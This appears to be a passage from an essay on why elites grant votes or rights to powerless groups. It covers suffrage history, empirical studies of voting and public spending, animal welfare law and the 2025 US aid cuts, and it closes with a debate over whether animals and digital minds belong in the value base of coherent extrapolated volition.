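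Llavador and Oxoby find both patterns in history. In 1874, Chilean conservatives extended the vote to poor farm workers, expecting their support. J.C. Christensen, a Liberal prime minister of Denmark, blocked further reform when he suspected it would not help his party.

Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that British parties extended the vote to gain support. The Conservatives passed the Reform Act of 1867 and lost the election of 1868. The Act increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the party was strongest. Llavador and Oxoby answer that this is evidence against the idea that politicians expected gratitude from new voters, whereas the parties in their model recruit people who share their economic interests. The Act still seems hard to reconcile with that model, in which a landlords' party never supports a partial extension. One possible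 explanation is that Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative leader in the Commons, led a minority and needed Liberal votes to pass anything.

Under this theory, whether a group without power gets the vote depends on how others expect it to vote. A party has no reason to give the vote to people who would support its rival, however badly they need help. It may also try to take the vote away from people who already have it, as French conservatives did in 1850.

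### Why men gave women the vote

Women's suffrage is the largest case of people gaining the vote without a serious threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it in Britain mostly to a change in social values. Suffragettes cut telegraph wires and bombed railway stations, but they could not have seized the state. Values could also matter more because less money was at stake. There are women in every class, so giving them the vote had little effect on how much the rich paid to the poor.

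They reject the same explanation for poor men because of the timing. The writings of Rousseau and Thomas Paine were circulating widely in Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Germany and Sweden became democracies long after Britain and France began extending the vote. If these ideas persuaded elites, it is hard to see why some took so much longer than others.

The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele thinks that values explain little about women's suffrage either. Her book *Forging the Franchise* argues that most elected politicians resisted giving women the vote until they had to do so to win elections. *Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) applies this argument to the 44 per cent of countries where women gained the vote gradually, after some men had it. In another 28 per cent, a colonial power or an occupying army imposed women's suffrage. In 15 per cent, men and women gained the vote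 together, and the rest followed a mixture of these paths.

In the gradual cases, reform needed politicians who faced real competition and believed that women would support their party. It also needed a women's movement, which put the issue on the agenda, gave politicians an idea of how women would vote, and could help get women to the polls afterwards. This explains why some legislatures rejected reform and then accepted it in the next session. Public attitudes rarely change so fast, but a party that fears losing the coming election can change its position in months, as Quebec's Liberals did in 1939.

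It also explains why conservatives often supported reform. In 32 countries that Teele examined, the head of state when women gained the vote was about equally likely to be from the left, the centre or the right. Many Chilean politicians thought that many potential female voters were loyal to the Catholic Church. Where conservatives expected to lose from reform, they tried to limit it to women who might support them. Norway began in 1907 with women who owned property, and Britain in 1918 with older and wealthier women.

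Another popular explanation, war service, also relies on a change of attitude. Democratic Audit's *Militancy shines on the big screen* points out that American women after the Civil War, British women after the Boer War and French women after the First World War all cited their wartime work and still did not get the vote, while women in several neutral countries did.

Electoral calculation explains the timing better than changed values do. But politicians in competitive elections had wanted extra votes for decades before they sought them from women, and changing attitudes may explain why they eventually did. Teele's explanation does not cover every case, since Turkey gave women the vote without a large movement demanding it. Where it does apply, women could offer a party votes that would be useful as soon as it let them vote. A group that could not vote even if the law allowed it could not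 make that offer.

### Husbands who were also fathers

English and American wives gained economic rights decades before they could vote. Before 1830 a married woman in either country could not own property, sign a contract, keep her earnings or claim custody of her children. England's reforms began with a custody law in 1839, followed by a divorce law in 1857 and property laws from 1870. By 1900 the law in both countries treated wives almost the same as husbands in all three areas.

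Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, explain the reforms by a conflict between a man's interests as a husband and as a father. A husband would like his own wife to have no rights, but he may want other men's wives to have them, because some of those wives are his daughters and others are the mothers of his children's future spouses, whom he wants to have a good education. In the model, mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, so a wife with more say in family decisions secures more schooling for them.

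In the model, a man's utility is

log(own consumption) + σ log(wife's consumption) + δ log(number of children) + γ × (average utility of the children).

The weight σ is below 1, so a husband who makes all the decisions gives his wife only a fraction σ of what he consumes. If σ is 0.66, she gets about 40 per cent of the couple's consumption. Equal bargaining power would give her half, leaving him with less. When education pays little, this loss usually outweighs what a man gains as a father. Once the return to education passes a threshold, men vote to share power with their wives.

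This implies that the less men care about their wives, the more reason they have to support reform, because their sons-in-law will treat their daughters worse. Men also have more reason to support reform the more they care about their children. Doepke and Tertilt show that the threshold exists if men give their children's welfare more than a third of the weight that women do, and that men who care too little about later generations never share power.

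The evidence is broadly consistent with this. The first American states to grant these rights were more urban and had more educated women. Debates in both countries also shifted over the century from the rights of husbands to the needs of children. Paid work is a less likely cause, since only 5 per cent of married American women were in the labour force as late as 1920. But cities, schools and new ideas about the family spread together, so it is hard to tell how much fathers' calculations contributed.

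Very few powerless groups have this kind of connection to their rulers. Every legislator with a daughter had a personal stake in how the law treated wives, but landowners seldom had children who became landless labourers, and a planter had no such reason to want other planters to treat enslaved people well.

### Property rights without a vote

Rulers may also want the people they rule to work harder. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, considers an elite that can seize whatever outsiders produce, so outsiders produce nothing beyond the raw materials they already have. The elite would gain if outsiders worked, but it cannot credibly promise not to seize what they produce. The ruler who wanted a channel dug had the same problem. Langtry's elite solves it without giving up any power.

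The solution is to make the elite larger. Suppose that the elite are the 15 people out of 100 who have secure property, and that a sack of grain spent on public works is worth a twentieth of a sack to each person. If the elite seizes the outsiders' grain, it prefers to divide it, because each member then gets a fifteenth of every sack. If it grants property rights to five more people, who then share in whatever it seizes, each member's share falls to a twentieth. Public works are now just as attractive, and the model assumes that the elite chooses them in a tie. The outsiders can see this, and they start to work because they will benefit from what the elite builds.

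Extending the vote benefits the elite only if the outsiders then produce enough extra. If each outsider has one sack of raw materials, an elite of 15 can seize 85 sacks, or about 5.7 each. If the elite grows to 20 and the other 80 people each produce an extra half sack, it has 120 sacks to spend on public works, which are worth 6 sacks to each person. If they each produced only an extra third of a sack, the elite would do better to stay at 15 and keep seizing.

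The elite never extends property rights to everyone. In the example it stops at 20 members, because each new member means one fewer person whose grain it can take. The other 80 still lose everything they produce, though they benefit from what that grain pays for. They also have only a weak incentive to work, since each gets back a twentieth of what their own effort adds. The model therefore has to assume that their effort is very productive at first.

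Langtry compares the model with China's reforms after 1978, when the Communist Party broke up collective farms, gave people more secure property and built roads and railways, all without extending voting rights. The comparison is only an illustration. The model assumes that the elite cannot take property rights back once it has granted them, and Acemoglu and Robinson make the same assumption about the vote. A ruling party that also controls the courts could more easily take back what it has granted.

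Langtry also considers an elite that cares about outsiders of its own ethnic or religious group. Such an elite is more willing to provide public works, but it grants property rights to fewer people, because its concern makes it prefer public works even when the elite is smaller. This leaves the outsiders more exposed, since an elite that stopped at 17 members because it cared about the rest would go back to seizing their grain if it ceased to care.

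### Paying because one wants to

An elite that cares enough about the poor will still want to pay them when a promise falls due, so it doesn't need a commitment device as long as it keeps caring. None of these works calculates how much concern is enough, but the new illustration below adapts the earlier worked example to calculate it.

For each rich person with 11 units of capital there are four poor people with 1 unit each. Suppose that extra income matters less to people the more they have, so that the logarithm of income measures a person's well-being. Each rich person gives the well-being of each of the four poor people a fraction a of the weight of their own. A tax at rate τ leaves the rich person with 11 − 8τ and each poor person with 1 + 2τ, so the rich person prefers the tax that maximizes

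ln(11 − 8τ) + 4a ln(1 + 2τ).

A small increase in the tax costs the rich person 8/(11 − 8τ) and is worth 8a/(1 + 2τ) to them through their concern for the poor. These are equal when

τ = (11a − 1) / (2 + 8a).

The tax cannot go below zero or above the workable maximum of 40 per cent.

| Weight on each poor person, a | Tax the rich choose | Income of a poor person | Income of a rich person |
|---|---|---|---|
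| 0.05 | 0% | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| 0.10 | 4% | 1.07 | 10.7 |
| 0.15 | 20% | 1.41 | 9.4 |
| 0.20 | 33% | 1.67 | 8.3 |
| 0.23 or more | 40% | 1.80 | 7.8 |

When a is 0.2, the rich tax themselves at 33 per cent in every period, whether or not the poor could revolt. A poor person then has an income of 1.67, more than the 1.5 a revolution would bring. When a is 0.23, the rich choose the same tax as a poor majority would. The poor could then live as well under this elite as in a democracy, and the elite would not have to promise them anything.

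But a modest fall in concern has a large effect. If a drops from 0.2 to 0.15, the tax falls from 33 to 20 per cent. If it drops below one eleventh, or about 0.09, transfers stop, although the rich still care somewhat about the poor. An extra unit of income matters eleven times as much to a poor person as to a rich one, so a rich person who gives the poor less than one eleventh weight would rather keep even the first unit. If extra income mattered equally to everyone, the rich would pay nothing until a reached 1. This is why the ruler who valued the peasants' grain at 60 per cent of the royal grain still kept all of it.

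### Binding oneself against a change of mind

A generous elite may worry that it or its heirs will become less generous. Its present values would then give it a reason to limit its own future choices, even though nobody is threatening it and it wants nothing in return.

In the example, a rich person with a at 0.2 thinks a 33 per cent tax is ideal. Poor voters would choose 40 per cent, and by this person's standards the loss from that is only about 3.5 per cent as large as the loss from having no tax. So this person would prefer to let the poor majority set the tax if the chance that the rich will have stopped paying in a given future period is above about 3.5 per cent.

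The case for doing so weakens quickly as concern falls. A rich person with a = 0.15 prefers a tax of 20 per cent and dislikes 40 per cent almost as much as zero, so the chance would have to exceed 80 per cent. An elite that wants to protect the poor from its own change of heart therefore has to act while it still cares a great deal, even though the protection seems least necessary then.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described someone in this position in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree.

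Parfit uses the story to ask whether the older man would still be the person to whom she made the promise. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complicated than Parfit allows. One complication is that people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. The older man may have become greedy, or he may have learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. A document that stops him from revoking the gift out of greed also stops him from correcting a mistake.

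The arrangement also gives the peasants no say. They depend on the wife to keep her promise, and her ideals may fade too. If the document required the peasants' consent instead of hers, they could keep the gift however much the couple changed, and could agree to alter it if it turned out to harm them.

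## How groups fare when others decide for them

The peasants in Parfit's story depend on a landowner's wife to protect their interests. James Mill, a Scottish philosopher and the father of John Stuart Mill, believed that much of the population could safely depend on others in this way. He argued this in his 1820 essay *Government*, and his critics replied with most of the arguments people still use.

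### Interests that someone else's vote is supposed to cover

James Mill argued that anyone with power over other people will take their property and make them work unless somebody can stop him. Voters must therefore share the interests of the whole community, or they will exploit everyone else. But Mill thought a smaller electorate could meet this condition, because some people's interests are already part of someone else's. In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*, he writes that such people "may be struck off without inconvenience". He names children, whose interests he takes to be part of their parents', and women, because he thought the interests of almost all women were part of their fathers' or husbands'. He also thought that limiting the vote to men over forty would do little harm, because most of them have sons.

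If Mill was right, a father needs no commitment device, since he would hurt himself by neglecting his daughter.

The Irish socialist William Thompson answered with a book, *Appeal of One Half the Human Race, Women* (1825). *Feminist Political Theory without Apology* (2020) treats it as the joint work of Thompson and Anna Doyle Wheeler, another Irish-born socialist. Thompson objects that Mill's exception contradicts his starting point. If men always abuse power over others, Mill has to explain why husbands don't, when English law gave them nearly complete power over their wives. Many women also had neither a father nor a husband. Even if the interests of husband and wife were identical, Thompson argues, her vote would protect him as well as his protects her, so Mill's argument gives no reason to exclude women rather than men. Finally, he argues that only equal civil rights could keep women's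 lives as good as men's, and that only equal political rights could keep civil rights equal.

Thomas Babington Macaulay, a Whig historian and politician, opposed universal suffrage, but he attacked the same passage. "Mill on Government" (1829, in *The Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches of Lord Macaulay*) says that Mill "placidly dogmatises away the interest of one half of the human race". Macaulay grants that a respectable Englishman may have the same interest as his wife, but he says this is because people enjoy being loved as well as obeyed, a motive Mill had left out of his account of human nature. If affection can restrain a husband, it might also restrain a king, which would greatly weaken Mill's case for representative government.

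James Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, gave the reply that is hardest to answer, because it allows that people in power may mean well. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he says he does not believe that Britain's ruling classes want to sacrifice the workers for their own benefit, and that they even make considerable sacrifices for the poor. But he argues that Parliament almost never looks at a question, such as a strike, as a working man would. The interest of people without a vote is "always in danger of being overlooked", and when rulers do consider it, they see it differently from how those people see it. He wanted women to have the vote too, though he would have refused it to people who could not read and given extra votes to the educated.

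The earlier calculation of how much an elite would pay if it cared about the poor left out his point. A rich person who cares a great deal but underestimates how badly the poor need the money will still choose too low a tax. Rulers can partly correct this by asking people what they need. Thompson's last question is harder to deal with, because rulers can stop caring even after they have asked.

### American children after their mothers could vote

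Twenty-nine of the 48 US states let women vote in at least some elections before the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote nationwide in 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) used the states' different dates to check whether children's deaths fell in each state once its women could vote. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The whole decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene helps to prevent. Legislators changed how they voted almost immediately. Public health spending rose by 36 per cent, according to a summary of this research by Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), and much of the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns.

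*Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2006), a preliminary draft, describes the design in more detail. Miller controlled for lasting differences between states, changes common to the whole country and each state's steady trend, so that only a sudden break at the date of the law would count. Deaths were not already falling unusually fast before the laws passed. The effect was similar in states that chose women's suffrage and in those where the amendment imposed it.

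The data are limited because in 1900 only ten states kept death records good enough for the national statistics. Infants under one did not benefit, perhaps because campaigns for hygiene in the home did little about poor care at birth. Miller attributes only about a tenth of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930 to women's suffrage.

The children gained although they still had no vote. This partly supports James Mill, because other people's votes did protect them. But Mill thought fathers' votes would be enough, and governments in these states did more to prevent children's deaths once mothers could vote as well. Mothers may have cared more than fathers or known more about what made children ill, but we can't tell which from the mortality figures.

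How long the protection lasted depended on how politicians expected mothers to vote. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which paid for prenatal centres, health conferences and home visits. A historian quoted by Miller attributes the act mainly to Congress's fear that women would punish it by voting as a bloc. By the late 1920s politicians could see that women did not vote that way, and the American Medical Association was campaigning against the programme. Congress let it end in 1929, though children needed it as much as before.

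Women's suffrage also helped some children more than others. In *Municipal Housekeeping*, Carruthers and Wanamaker (2015) attributed up to a third of the rise in school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the Nineteenth Amendment. But Southern states still kept most Black women from voting, and white schools gained far more than Black ones. They concluded that women's suffrage therefore widened racial inequality in school spending. Black families in the South, like the labourers of 1832, fell further behind when a reform gave the vote to others.

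### A voting machine that people who could not read could use

It is hard to measure how much a vote helps people when politicians grant it deliberately, because their reasons for granting it may also lead them to treat the new voters better. In Brazil, the government gave millions of people an effective vote almost by accident.

Brazilians already had universal suffrage in 1994, but to vote for a state legislator they had to write a name or a five-digit number on a paper ballot that had only written instructions, and 23 per cent of adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials discarded many blank and incorrect ballots. In the mid-1990s the electoral authority developed an electronic machine to make counting faster and cheaper. It took voters through the choices one at a time, showed them the candidate's photograph and warned them if they typed a number that matched no candidate.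 Fewer votes were wasted, which the head designer later called a surprise.

There were not enough voting machines in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, Fujiwara (2015) compared municipalities just above this cutoff with those just below it, which should have been similar in other ways. The machines reduced wasted votes in state legislature elections by more than a tenth of turnout, and the effect was larger where more people were illiterate. Left-wing parties also won a larger share of the vote.

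Fujiwara compared states to find out whether policy changed. If 70 per cent of a state's voters lived in municipalities above the line, those voters switched to the machines in 1998 and the other 30 per cent in 2002. In a state where only 30 per cent lived above the line, most voters switched in 2002. Health spending grew faster first in states where most voters switched in 1998, and then in states where most switched in 2002. Fujiwara estimates that giving about a tenth of voters an effective vote raised state health spending by 34 per cent over eight years.

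Poorer Brazilians depend on public health care, while richer ones often pay for private treatment. Among uneducated mothers, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with low birth weight fell by half a percentage point. Fujiwara found no such improvement among more educated mothers.

The spending estimates come from only 27 states. Some other influence could explain the results, but it would have had to favour one set of states until 2002 and the other set afterwards, matching the change in the elections, and Fujiwara found no sign of one. The people who benefited had held the legal right to vote all along, but politicians had less reason to compete for their support while so many of their ballots went uncounted.

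### Black Southerners who lost the vote and regained it

Southern states took the vote from most Black citizens around 1900, and federal law restored it in 1965, so economists can look for effects of both losing the vote and regaining it.

*Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1870 and 1920, as the states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests at different times. Each of these laws reduced turnout by 8 to 22 per cent. The number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23 per cent in Black schools and did not change significantly in white ones. Farmland values per acre rose by about 3.5 per cent, even though Black workers were leaving. Naidu estimates that Black workers together lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 per cent.

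Acemoglu and Robinson used the South to show how an elite can use force to cancel the effect of a vote. Naidu's results suggest that Black men's votes still had some effect in the 1890s, although some historians believe that violence had already excluded Black voters and the disenfranchisement laws merely confirmed it. Before the laws passed, turnout was not falling faster in the counties where they applied than elsewhere, but it dropped by about a quarter immediately afterwards. Even Democrats who won by fraud had to spend some money on Black voters or on the brokers who managed their votes.

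The schooling estimate is less certain than the turnout estimate because it relies on few states and years. When Naidu also accounts for the secret ballot, which some states introduced in the same period, the effect on Black schools shrinks and is not quite statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

Black people kept some of the gains they made during Reconstruction even after they lost political power. According to *Was Freedom Road a Dead End?* (2025), they made greater social and economic advances where federal troops and officials had enforced Reconstruction more strictly, and the difference lasted at least until the early twentieth century. This is probably because Black political power led to higher local property taxes, which paid for more schooling, and pupils kept what they had learned even if a later government cut the schools' funding.

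The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended literacy tests in the Southern states that still used them. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration in those states rose from about 34 to 56 per cent. In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) examined whether state governments then sent more money to counties with larger Black populations. Because funding could have shifted without the act, they compared these states with Southern states that had no literacy test. Funding shifted towards these counties in both groups of states, but the shift was larger where the tests had ended.

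For the average county in those states, the difference was 12.4 per cent more money per head over about fifteen years, most of it for education. The estimate changed as the study developed, and Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives 16.4 per cent from a later version. The published article, *Valuing the Vote* (2014), reports the same pattern in turnout and state funds. White residents of these counties may have shared in the money, but more Black teenagers also enrolled in school there.

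Hardly any of the politicians who sent this money were Black. The South had no Black governors in those years and few Black legislators. White politicians behaved differently because they now needed Black votes. George Wallace, who had promised permanent segregation when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, was courting Black voters within a decade.

Black voters also did not need a majority to gain from the vote, though the poor do in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model. As Cascio and Washington point out, a governor can build schools and roads for several groups at once, so it is worth spending money on any group that might help form a winning coalition.

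### Why democracy may leave inequality unchanged

If poor people gain so much from voting, countries that become democratic should become more equal. Acemoglu and Robinson tested this with the economists Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015). They reviewed earlier research, which they described as "full of contradictory results" (quoted in Fujiwara), and then followed countries that had become either more or less democratic since 1960. Democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income and increased secondary school enrolment, but they found no robust effect on inequality.

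In the theory that elites extend the vote to make a promise credible, the poor accept the vote because they expect it to narrow the gap between them and the rich. If incomes usually stay about as unequal as before, the vote is a weaker guarantee than the theory assumes.

The four economists suggest several reasons. The rich may keep control by other means, as in the model of captured democracy. The middle class may spend the extra taxes on itself. Democracy may also open careers and businesses to people the old regime shut out, some of whom then become much richer than their neighbours.

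The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Statistics on income inequality don't include prenatal visits or extra teachers, so poor Brazilians could gain a good deal from the voting machines even if the distribution of incomes didn't change. Those statistics are also unreliable in many countries and could miss a moderate effect. Studies of European countries tend to find that extending the vote had less effect on public spending than it did in the United States, so the American results may not apply everywhere. The case that votes bring a group more public services is fairly strong, but the case that they bring it a large share of rich people's income, as the 2000 model describes, is much weaker.

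### Two centuries of laws against cruelty to animals

In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to mistreat horses, cattle and sheep. It banned bear-baiting in 1835 and has strengthened these laws several times since. Few groups of people without a vote have had legal protection for so long. Animals got this protection even though they cannot vote or organize a revolt, and a group like that gets nothing in the Acemoglu–Robinson model.

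People have enforced the laws against animal cruelty on animals' behalf. In 1824 campaigners founded what is now the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which paid inspectors and prosecuted offenders at a time when most of Britain had no professional police. Its supporters could vote, or at least knew people who could. The laws also required most people to give up nothing, since few wanted to take part in practices such as bear-baiting. And a ban stays in force until it is repealed, which no politician has had much reason to attempt.

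Protection is far weaker where it would be expensive. Anger that dealers were selling stolen pet dogs to laboratories helped bring about the US Animal Welfare Act of 1966, but the act does not cover how farmers raise animals for food. In 2002 Congress also excluded rats, mice and birds bred for research, which are the great majority of laboratory animals. Federal rules on humane slaughter exclude chickens, which make up more than nine in ten of the land animals Americans slaughter. Many states exempt customary farming methods from their cruelty laws, so a practice becomes legal if enough farmers adopt it.

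When others decide for a group, its conditions can get worse while the law stays the same. In the mid-twentieth century, egg producers moved most of their hens into small wire cages without needing any legislature to repeal a ban on cruelty. The cages made eggs cheaper, and few voters ever saw the inside of a hen house.

Voters have since reversed some of this. In 2018 Californians passed Proposition 12 with about 63 per cent of the vote. It bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, and the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge from pork producers in 2023. The European Union has banned the barest cages for hens since 2012. About 1.4 million Europeans later signed a petition against cages of all kinds, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline amid worries about costs and food prices. The petition's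 organizers took the Commission to court over the broken promise, which the hens could not do themselves.

Courts have applied these laws when people bring the case, but American judges have refused to let animals claim rights of their own. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that an elephant named Happy could not challenge her confinement in the Bronx Zoo through habeas corpus, the procedure prisoners use to contest their detention.

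James Mill's idea of included interests fits a pet dog quite well. Its owner loves it, sees it every day and would be furious if a laboratory took it. Almost nobody is that attached to a particular hen, and the people who see hens most often save money by keeping them in cages.

### Foreign aid before and after 2025

People who depend on another country's aid cannot vote there either. Their position is less secure than a pet's in one important way, because aid stops unless politicians keep funding it, while a ban on cruelty stays in force without further action.

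American health aid seemed safe for about twenty years. President George W. Bush started PEPFAR, a programme to prevent and treat HIV abroad, in 2003, and Congress renewed it under presidents of both parties. Churches, health charities and foreign policy officials supported it for different reasons. The cost was small, since all foreign aid took only about 1 per cent of the federal budget. But few Americans chose a candidate because of aid, and most knew little about it. In surveys by KFF, a health policy research organization, people guessed on average that foreign aid took about a quarter of the budget.

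On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a pause in foreign development aid. By March the government had cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency, and it closed the agency on 1 July. Congress had approved the money for these programmes but did little to defend it, and in July it voted to cancel about $8 billion of foreign aid.

The courts helped aid organizations more than the people those organizations served. In March the Supreme Court left in place an order that the government pay about $2 billion for work that contractors and charities had already done. In September it allowed the administration to withhold another $4 billion that Congress had approved for aid, because the organizations suing for it probably had no right to sue. Unlike a charity with an unpaid bill, a patient who needed HIV drugs the following month had no claim to take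 to court.

Researchers disagree about how many people the cuts will kill. In a 2025 *Lancet* paper, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues compared death rates from 2001 to 2021 in 133 countries and territories that received different amounts of USAID money per person. They estimated that the agency had prevented about 91 million deaths in that time, and that the cuts would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. But countries that received more aid may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The forecast also depends on the cuts lasting and nobody replacing the money.

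Other estimates start from what it costs each programme to save a life. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, used this method to estimate that American aid had been saving roughly 3.3 million lives a year. The government kept some of the most effective programmes, so the cuts would cause fewer deaths than that. Brooke Nichols, a health researcher at Boston University, modelled the cuts disease by disease and estimated that they had caused about 600,000 deaths by November 2025, two thirds of them children.

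All of these figures are calculated estimates, since nobody has counted the deaths. Counting them will be difficult because the government also stopped paying for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which many poor countries rely on to measure how many children die. The estimates differ several-fold, but even the lower ones imply hundreds of thousands of deaths a year.

Britain had tried to bind itself by law to protect its aid. An act of 2015 requires the government to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid every year, but sets no penalty for missing the target. The government only has to explain itself to Parliament, and missing the target doesn't make anything it does unlawful. Ministers cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021 and announced in February 2025 that it would fall to 0.3 per cent by 2027, to pay for defence. The money had also begun to go to different people, and in 2023 more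 than a quarter of British aid paid for refugees and asylum seekers inside Britain.

### How high the benefits are and how long they last

People without a vote can receive a great deal. On any of these estimates, American aid kept very large numbers of people alive for about 1 per cent of the federal budget, which is more than many governments have done for their own poor voters. So a group's lack of a vote doesn't show that it is doing badly now. But Miller, Fujiwara, Naidu, and Cascio and Washington show that governments spent more on what a group needed, or on its children, when it gained an effective vote, and less when it lost one.

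There is less evidence about stability, because none of the four studies compares how often voters and non-voters lose a benefit they already have. American policy in 2025 allows a rough comparison. In July, Congress cut planned spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, by about $900 billion over ten years, even though Medicaid patients who are citizens can vote. But the cut required a new law, which passed the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. Congress also gave most states until January 2027, after the November 2026 elections, to start the new work requirements. The administration stopped most foreign aid, whose recipients generally can't vote in American elections, within weeks of taking office and without asking Congress first.

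Medicaid patients and foreign aid recipients differed in more than the vote. Hospitals and state governments also depend on Medicaid money and lobbied to keep it, while aid recipients had few allies with as much at stake. Voters can also lose the vote, as Black Southerners did. But in 2025 Medicaid patients had more than a year's warning, and an election in which to respond, before the main changes reached them. Patients in foreign clinics had neither, and many learned that their treatment had ended when they found the clinic closed.

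## Concern without a vote in an AI's value target

Patients abroad who relied on American aid depended on people who did not need their votes, as they found out when the American government ended most of its aid programmes. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would leave many more beings in that position, because the idealized wishes of an initial group would settle the AI's value target. A pig, a person born next century or a conscious computer program would count only as far as that group cared about them. But unlike an electorate, the group's members would first learn more and think for longer, and CEV's supporters hope that this would widen their concern.

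### Why Yudkowsky begins with living humans

Yudkowsky argues against putting all mammals in the extrapolation base. People who want to include them may be wrong about how much mammals matter, he says, and including mammals from the start could make that mistake permanent. If these people are right, other humans will come to agree after enough reflection, and an AI acting on humanity's idealized wishes will protect mammals without giving them a say. He adds that nobody knows what an animal would want if it knew more and thought faster. He imagines animals outvoting humans and choosing to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.

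Yudkowsky also replies on political grounds that some people may not care about animals even after reflection, and that the programmers have no special reason to side with those who do. People who care can use some of their own influence to protect animals. Yudkowsky expects a small minority with strong feelings to be able to prevent harm to animals, because few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence could provide for everyone.

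As Yudkowsky notes, the arguments about possible mistakes and strange wishes would also let the AI's builders idealize only themselves, on the grounds that the idealized builders will give everyone else a say if they deserve one. The political argument is what distinguishes excluding other people from excluding nonhuman mammals. Nonhuman mammals don't sponsor the project or decide whether to let it go ahead, and they won't get angry with people who try to take over the world. "Everyone now alive" is also a simple boundary that people can agree on without haggling. The same reasoning leaves out the dead, since they can't object.

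The concern with conflict goes back to the original proposal, where Yudkowsky lists "Avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic" as one of the aims. The "initial dynamic" is the procedure the AI starts with.

### A say for those who could fight over the AI

The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model reasons in much the same way. It gives the vote to people who could otherwise overthrow it and nothing to a group that can never revolt. Yudkowsky's programmers give weight to people who could otherwise oppose the project, and beings that cannot oppose it start with none. Yudkowsky doesn't draw this parallel; it is a new inference from comparing the two arguments.

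The parallel also helps explain why these people would get a say and not just an assurance. Suppose the builders told a rival country that its people were not in the base, but promised to care about them. The rival would have to trust wishes that nobody had calculated yet and would have no remedy once the AI was running, so it would have good reason to keep fighting. Yudkowsky wants a target that people can agree on now and that the AI's eventual builders will still be pursuing, and suggests that commitment mechanisms might hold them to it.

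Fear of a fight can't be the whole explanation, because the base includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. Yudkowsky includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, and because they will live in the future the AI shapes. But he adds that their relatives might take offence and that including them keeps the boundary simple, and both of these reasons concern people who can object.

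Fairness plays a larger part in the 2004 paper, where Yudkowsky asks what advice to give terrorists who are about to build a superintelligence and want to avoid a terrible mistake. The best advice is to count everyone's idealized wishes, and a builder who would want the terrorists to follow it should follow it too. This argument works as a bargain among people who could each have been the builder. A pig could never have been the builder, so people gain nothing by agreeing to treat pigs as they would want pigs to treat them.

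Yudkowsky does worry about beings outside the base, because perhaps 90 per cent of humanity would, even after reflection, want to keep conscious artificial beings as slaves. As a safeguard, he would give the project's contributors a veto over the whole outcome, based on their idealized wishes. If they reject it, the AI recalculates without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that outcome too, the AI shuts down. This gives artificial beings a second group whose concern might save them, but still no say of their own.

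### Moret's case for including every sentient being

Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes a base that contains every being capable of good or bad experiences, including humans, animals and any conscious digital minds.

Moret compares the humans-only base with two narrower ones that most people would reject, one containing only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI and the other containing only men. After reflection, the executive or the men might care about everyone equally. But if they didn't, everyone outside the base could suffer, and Moret argues that a humans-only base exposes other species to the same risk.

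The gamble may be worse for nonhumans than it would be for women. Humans generally care less about other species than about each other, and factory farming shows how badly people can treat animals. If men had kept women in such conditions, a men-only base would look even more dangerous than it does. Nonhumans would also be easier to harm on a large scale. Someone could easily copy a suffering digital mind, whereas human victims would try to resist or escape. People might spread wildlife to other planets because they enjoy nature, or run simulations detailed enough that the beings inside feel pain, without knowing or much minding what the animals or simulated beings went through. If these beings were in the base, their own wish not to suffer would count.

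Moret also replies to Yudkowsky that a real chance that a being is sentient is enough reason to include it. Predators may have violent wishes, but their victims' wishes would count against those wishes. And if it would be unfair to leave out babies because they can't object, it is unfair to leave out pigs for the same reason. Moret argues that if people had chosen the base several generations ago by what seemed acceptable at the time, they would have excluded many powerless humans.

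The comparison with men makes a stronger case for the risk than for the remedy. An AI could idealize a woman's wishes in the same way as a man's. To work out what a squirrel would want if it understood moral arguments, designers would have to give it a kind of thought that no squirrel has, and their choices might determine the answer. Moret replies that humans also lack the abilities of their idealized selves, but the gap is far larger for a squirrel. The argument about suffering assumes much less, because a squirrel can want its pain to stop without understanding anything.

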